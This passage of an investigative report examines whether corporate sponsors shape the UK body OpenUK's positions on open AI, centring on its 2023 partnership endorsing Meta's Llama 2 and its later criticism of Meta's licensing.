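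OpenUK might have to register if a sponsor paid it specifically to raise something with a minister. It would then have to name the sponsor, but not disclose the fee or what it said. Otherwise, the best public record of its lobbying is the government's lists of ministers' meetings, which name the outside organisations and briefly describe the subject. Scotland has a stricter register, which covers organisations' own staff when they lobby members of the Scottish Parliament face to face.

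OpenUK could have to disclose more if it gets the parliamentary group it wants. Brock's October 2025 slides include a "hope to create Open Technology APPG". An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest. It has no official powers, but it can publish reports and question ministers. Outside organisations often supply its secretariat, which arranges meetings and may draft reports. It is unclear whether any MPs have taken up OpenUK's idea.

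An APPG must register any outside benefit, including help in kind, worth more than £1,500 in a year from one source. If OpenUK's staff ran the group's secretariat, the group would have to name OpenUK and put a value on their time. A group that receives more than £12,500 in a year must also publish a statement of its income and spending.

Parliament's rules have also required a not-for-profit secretariat to name, at least on request, any company that gave it more than £5,000 in the previous year. OpenUK already names most of its corporate backers, but this disclosure would show for the first time which of them pay more than a token amount.

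## Does industry backing shape OpenUK's positions on open AI?

There is no public evidence that a sponsor has dictated any of OpenUK's positions on AI. Most of those positions suit at least one sponsor, but this is weak evidence of influence, because companies tend to fund organisations that already agree with them.

### How backing could matter

Money could affect what OpenUK says without anyone asking for a favour. It could happen in several ways, and each would leave different evidence:

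- Sponsors could influence which subjects OpenUK studies. The sign would be a gap, such as a topic that embarrasses sponsors and that similar organisations cover but OpenUK doesn't.
- OpenUK could depend on companies for data and speakers. Its conclusions might then change if it used another source.
- Directors could bring their employers' views to the board. Minutes would show who proposed a position and who stayed out of the vote.
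- Staff could soften criticism for fear of losing a sponsor. OpenUK would then be gentler with its funders than with other companies, or would change its tone when a sponsor arrived or left.
- Companies could select bodies that share their views. OpenUK would have held its positions before the money came, and would keep them if it stopped.

Selection is the least objectionable of these, but it still matters. Even if money changes nobody's mind, people whose opinions attract funding can use a staff and a conference to reach ministers, an advantage that others lack.

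OpenUK doesn't appear to publish the drafts, emails or minutes that would largely show whether industry backing shapes its positions, so the remaining evidence is its public positions and their timing. The most informative cases are those where OpenUK's position could harm a sponsor's interests.

### The Llama 2 endorsement

Meta released Llama 2, a large language model like those that run chatbots, under its own licence on 18 July 2023. Meta had restricted the first Llama to researchers, but the model leaked within about a week and developers quickly began building on it.

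OpenUK (2023) announced its support on the day Meta released Llama 2. It joined a statement that "Opening today's Llama models will let everyone benefit from this technology." Brock called the decision "a no-brainer" and said the board had backed it unanimously. OpenUK described the release as "open innovation", but said that the licence would not meet the Open Source Definition and that Llama 2 therefore "should not be officially described as 'open source'". This contradicted its partner Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was describing Llama 2 as open source.

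OpenUK was less careful about what the licence restricted. According to the text quoted in OpenSource Connections' *Is Llama 2 open source?*, companies needed separate permission from Meta if they had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2's release. In practice, this restricted Meta's largest existing rivals from the start. Brock called it "a potential restriction for the future" and calculated that it would apply only to services used by more than 13.5% of the world's internet users. The arithmetic is right, but a start-up that grew to 700 million users after the release would not need permission.

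Google was one of the obvious targets, and it had sponsored OpenUK's conference that February. The endorsement therefore didn't suit every backer.

OpenUK's announcement also left out a second restriction, a ban on using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. The OpenSource Connections post, by an OpenUK ambassador, treats this as potentially the bigger problem because many more people would want to use Llama 2 this way. The omission was significant because OpenUK was promoting the release as a basis for community development. OpenUK did mention the ban in its 2026 account.

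Other sponsors stood to gain. Microsoft was Meta's "preferred" provider of the model, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023). Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had sponsored the AI report that OpenUK published five days earlier. Woodward of GitHub had recently joined the board, and the board's chair worked for Arm. It is unclear whether either man declared an interest. However, the vote was unanimous, and the board also included people with no obvious stake in Llama, such as Rumbul of the Rust Foundation.

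OpenUK had been in contact with Meta before the release. Chris Yiu, Meta's director of policy, spoke alongside Brock at the briefing for OpenUK's reports on 13 July, according to OpenUK's newsletter. In its press release that day, OpenUK (2023) was already promoting an "open" approach to AI for the UK. This fits the idea that Meta looked for allies and found one in OpenUK. But the briefing was only five days before the release, and discussions with Meta could have begun while OpenUK was still writing the report. The contributors included the Open Source Initiative as well as Microsoft, so OpenUK had not limited itself to companies' views.

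### Was OpenUK alone?

In its 2024 annual report, OpenUK says it was the only open source or open technology organisation on Meta's list of launch partners and remains "very proud" of the decision. The claim is probably true, but the evidence for it comes from OpenUK. Meta (2023) published a list of people who signed the supporting statement, including some from IBM, Nvidia and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In August 2026, that list did not include Brock or anyone identified as representing OpenUK. Meta also named partner companies, and ITPro's *Meta's Llama 2 is the 'first' free ChatGPT competitor* mentions several of them but reports OpenUK's support separately.

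In July 2026, Brock made the larger claim that OpenUK was "the only open tech organisation to support" the release. That is harder to defend, because the Open Source Initiative had also welcomed wider access to the model, although it objected to the licence and to Meta's description of it.

OpenUK may have differed from its peers because it is independent, but the peers may also have had good reasons to stay away.

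### Criticism of the release

Most of the criticism in 2023 was about Meta's use of the words "open source". In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It objected to the license's limit on large companies and to its acceptable use policy, which banned uses including critical infrastructure. It argued that some of the banned uses could be highly beneficial and that nobody can know in advance which ones will be.

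Vaughan-Nichols (2023) collected similar complaints in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*. The analyst Stephen O'Grady compared the licence to saying Linux was open source "unless you worked at Facebook". Karen Sandler, head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, said the policy on banned uses was worded so broadly that Meta could apply it subjectively. She had also noticed no public consultation on the licence. OpenUK had treated the policy on banned uses as a strength and suggested that it might influence future regulation.

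OpenUK and the Open Source Initiative agreed that Llama 2 was a useful release but not open source. The initiative asked Meta to correct its claim that the model was open source, while OpenUK became a launch partner. The initiative has also had Google and Microsoft as sponsors, so corporate funding alone doesn't explain the difference. OpenUK's broader remit explains some of it, because supporting "open technology" can include supporting releases that aren't open source.

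The computer scientist Wendy Hall raised a safety objection, saying that opening up AI was "like giving people a template to build a bomb". In an opinion piece for TheArticle, *For AI, Meta's release of Llama 2 is a game changer*, Brock replied that search engines already make such information available. This reply is weak because it doesn't address whether a model could give someone more help than a search engine. Brock's stronger argument was that if a few foreign companies control closed models, British users will depend on technology they can't inspect or repair. Brock also asked Meta to release the training data and the "recipe". A note under the article disclosed OpenUK's partnership with Meta.

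### From partner to critic

By May 2025, Brock was criticising Meta in public. Meta had sponsored a study by the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts many large open source projects, on the economic benefits of open source AI. In ITPro's *Meta faces new 'open washing' accusations with AI whitepaper*, Brock said that Llama wasn't open source under any definition, and that its commercial restriction "interrupts the free flow at the heart of open source licensing". Brock had played down the same kind of restriction two years earlier.

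The criticism was consistent with OpenUK's original position. OpenUK had never called Llama open source, and Brock still described Meta's work as a step in the right direction. But Brock now gave the restriction much more weight, partly because the EU had begun to give open source AI lighter legal obligations, so a misleading label could give a company a legal advantage. Meta had also kept using the label. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* makes the same complaint about the Llama 3 models.

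This episode suggests that the partnership did not give Meta lasting protection from criticism. It is weaker evidence of how OpenUK treats its sponsors, since Meta isn't known to be one.

OpenUK shared the article on its own site under the headline *ITPro reflects on the risk of sponsorship from meta* (2025). OpenUK therefore seems to accept that a company's sponsorship can cast doubt on research about its products. The same standard should apply to OpenUK's own research when GitHub provides both money and data.

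In July 2026, OpenUK defended the endorsement in a report marking the third anniversary of Llama 2. It conceded that the release was "perhaps not as open as they would have liked", but called it one of the most influential steps in the history of AI openness. It argued in part that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by "distilling" other models (training on their output), including Llama 2. This seems to be backwards, because DeepSeek used R1's output to train smaller models, some of them based on later versions of Llama. The example therefore doesn't show Llama 2's influence, though Llama 2 may still have been very influential, since it gave many developers their first capable model that they could legally use in a product.

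In the report, OpenUK also attributes part of Llama's success to Meta's "significant marketing and policy funding" and to the many reports commissioned from technology policy organisations. It doesn't name those organisations or say whether it was one of them. It also notes that all the models Meta had produced under its new AI chief, Alexandr Wang, were closed as of July 2026.

### Other positions and sponsors' interests

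OpenUK's sponsors don't all have the same interests in AI policy. Red Hat sells software and support for running open systems, and Arm benefits when more devices can run AI. Google and Microsoft release some open-weight models, but they also sell access to closed ones. The table compares OpenUK's main positions with those interests. The assessments are inferences from what the companies sell, and the companies may disagree with them.

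| OpenUK's position or practice | Sponsors it probably suits | Sponsors it may not suit |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI openness a government priority (2024) | Red Hat, Arm, GitHub | Google and Microsoft, as sellers of closed models |
| Measure openness part by part | Companies that release weights but not data | The same companies, if the scores are poor |
| Don't spend public money on new large models (2026) | Google, Microsoft, GitHub | None clearly |
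| Create a UK foundation for open source (2026) | Possibly Arm, which is based in the UK | Sponsors that already support American foundations |
| Beware of US companies' influence over new foundations (2026) | None clearly | Google, Microsoft |
| Use GitHub data to compare countries | GitHub, Microsoft | None clearly |

OpenUK's 2024 manifesto made three requests to the new government: openness, open source skills and better use of open source in the public sector. Data Centre Solutions' *OpenUK launches "The Open Manifesto"* reports that OpenUK wanted AI's algorithms and scientific insights to be open and shared. This went well beyond what Google or Microsoft does with its main commercial models. OpenUK had also supported open AI earlier. It published a survey before the first global AI summit in November 2023, and Alsop's *75% of business professionals want LLMs to be open* (2023) reports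 that 83% of business professionals surveyed said open models were important for transparency and security. In 2025, Brock was still arguing that "the countries that back openness will back the winners", as Computer Weekly's *OpenUK Public Good AI report 2025, good (could do better)* (2025) reports. This consistency makes it plausible that sponsors who wanted a champion for open AI chose OpenUK because it already held that position.

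OpenUK's position on copyright is a better example of one that suits its large sponsors. AI developers want legal certainty that they can train models on publicly available material, whether the finished model is open or closed. OpenUK complains that British governments have failed to settle the question and wrongly treat it as a contest between AI and the creative industries. It argues, correctly, that researchers and open source developers also need an answer. But the speakers announced for its 2024 discussion of the issue were a Microsoft lawyer, a computer scientist and the chair of OpenUK's finance advisory board. None represented writers, artists or publishers. Sponsors may have influenced who took part, although a technology organisation might well have chosen the same panel without any sponsors.

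OpenUK thinks it is probably better to judge the openness of a model's weights, code, data and documentation separately than to use a single definition, and it has promoted work on this method by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The method suits companies that release only some of these parts, because they get partial credit, but it also makes the missing parts obvious. *Opening up ChatGPT*, the Open Source Initiative's account of the Radboud method, says that Meta's Llama 2 came out as "the least open of all 'open' models". OpenUK has therefore spent years promoting a method that makes Meta, its former partner, look bad. It has also criticised the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition of open source AI, which SUSE, a former general sponsor of OpenUK, endorsed.

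OpenUK's opposition to new large models is more convenient for its sponsors. Lwin quotes Brock as saying the data shows the UK "is not well served by throwing money at" them. Brock would rather support agents (AI systems that carry out tasks), developer tools and other software that works with models. A publicly funded British model could compete with Google's and Microsoft's, while the tools OpenUK favours are mostly on Microsoft's GitHub.

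The data doesn't really support this conclusion. OpenUK counted AI projects on GitHub with at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The UK came third with 161, behind the US with 1,131 and China with 685. But OpenUK could identify the country of fewer than half the projects, and it acknowledges that stars measure attention rather than quality or use. Developers mostly publish models on Hugging Face, for which OpenUK had no data by country. The figures show that Britain is fairly good at making popular AI software, but not what it would gain from building a large model.

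OpenUK has other reasons for its view. Large models are extremely expensive, and OpenUK reports that a planned government-backed British model probably won't be open source. The Tony Blair Institute has also argued that the UK needs an open source AI lab more than its own ChatGPT, although the institute also has a major technology donor, Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison.

OpenUK can't entirely avoid relying on GitHub, since most open source developers use it and few other sources allow comparisons between countries. OpenUK also warns that Chinese developers use GitHub less than others do. But its main measure of success comes from a company that sponsors it and employs its chair, and makes activity on GitHub look like national strength. In the 2026 report, Brock writes that Britain's leadership "is clear when we look to GitHub". This reliance could affect OpenUK's conclusions even if nobody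 at GitHub interfered.

### Has OpenUK criticised its sponsors?

The strongest evidence against self-censorship is also in the 2026 report. OpenUK warns that the $350,000 top membership of the Agentic AI Foundation, a new American body that maintains shared tools for AI agents, could concentrate power in a few companies. It also reports concerns that Akrites, a security project whose backers include Google and Microsoft, could give large companies more control over older open source software. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body to set AI standards. OpenUK calls the proposal "very considered", but warns that a few big funders could in effect buy control of the body.

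OpenUK treats Red Hat similarly. Karan Saini, OpenUK's research manager, examines Lightwell, a service from IBM and Red Hat that supplies security fixes to paying customers. Saini worries that services like this will protect those who can pay before everyone else, and points out that none of the companies involved publishes how long the public has to wait. Saini also credits Red Hat for promising to send its fixes back to the original projects.

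An organisation afraid of its sponsors would probably have left these passages out. The passages are fairly mild, and OpenUK often attributes the harshest points to unnamed critics. Still, all three companies remained general sponsors when the report came out. Their decisions on whether to renew would be more informative.

OpenUK itself wants a UK foundation to host open source projects and distribute public funding, and it would be an obvious candidate to run the foundation or help set it up. Warnings about American foundations strengthen the case for a British one. OpenUK's ambitions may explain its position on this subject better than its sponsors' wishes do.

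### The argument over corporate openness

The best argument critics of corporate "open AI" advocacy have is that companies open up technology when it helps them commercially, keep control of the terms, and can stop when it no longer helps. Llama 2 gave developers a reason to choose Meta over OpenAI, and Meta also earned money from cloud companies that sold access to it. A respected non-profit that endorses such a release makes a business strategy look like a public service, even if everything the non-profit says is accurate and nobody was bribed.

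Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the French AI company Pleias, makes a version of this argument in OpenUK's own 2026 report. Open source software became a commons partly because some licences require later versions to stay open. Model weights have no established equivalent, and outsiders can't easily produce the next version if the company keeps its data and training code private. "A community built on a revocable gift is not a commons", Stasenko writes. Meta's move towards closed models is a good example.

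OpenUK's best reply is that a restricted model was much more useful than no model. Very few organisations could afford to train such a model in 2023, and a company that stops releasing new models can't easily remove the old ones from people's computers. OpenUK told the public that the licence wasn't open source, asked Meta for more, and later criticised the company. It also published Stasenko's essay, which it had no reason to do if it wanted to protect Meta's reputation.

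This is a good defence of welcoming the release but a less convincing one of becoming a partner, because OpenUK could have praised the model and refused to partner until Meta improved the licence. Such pressure sometimes works. The OpenSource Connections post says that the developers of another model, Falcon, changed their licence "almost overnight" after people complained that it wasn't open. Meta was a much larger company and might have ignored OpenUK, but OpenUK's announcement doesn't mention asking for or receiving any concession.

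There seems to be no published criticism of OpenUK's funding. The critics of Llama 2 blamed Meta, and Vaughan-Nichols even quoted Brock to support the point that the licence wasn't an approved one. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence that OpenUK's funding is harmless, because OpenUK is small and journalists have had little reason to investigate who pays for it.
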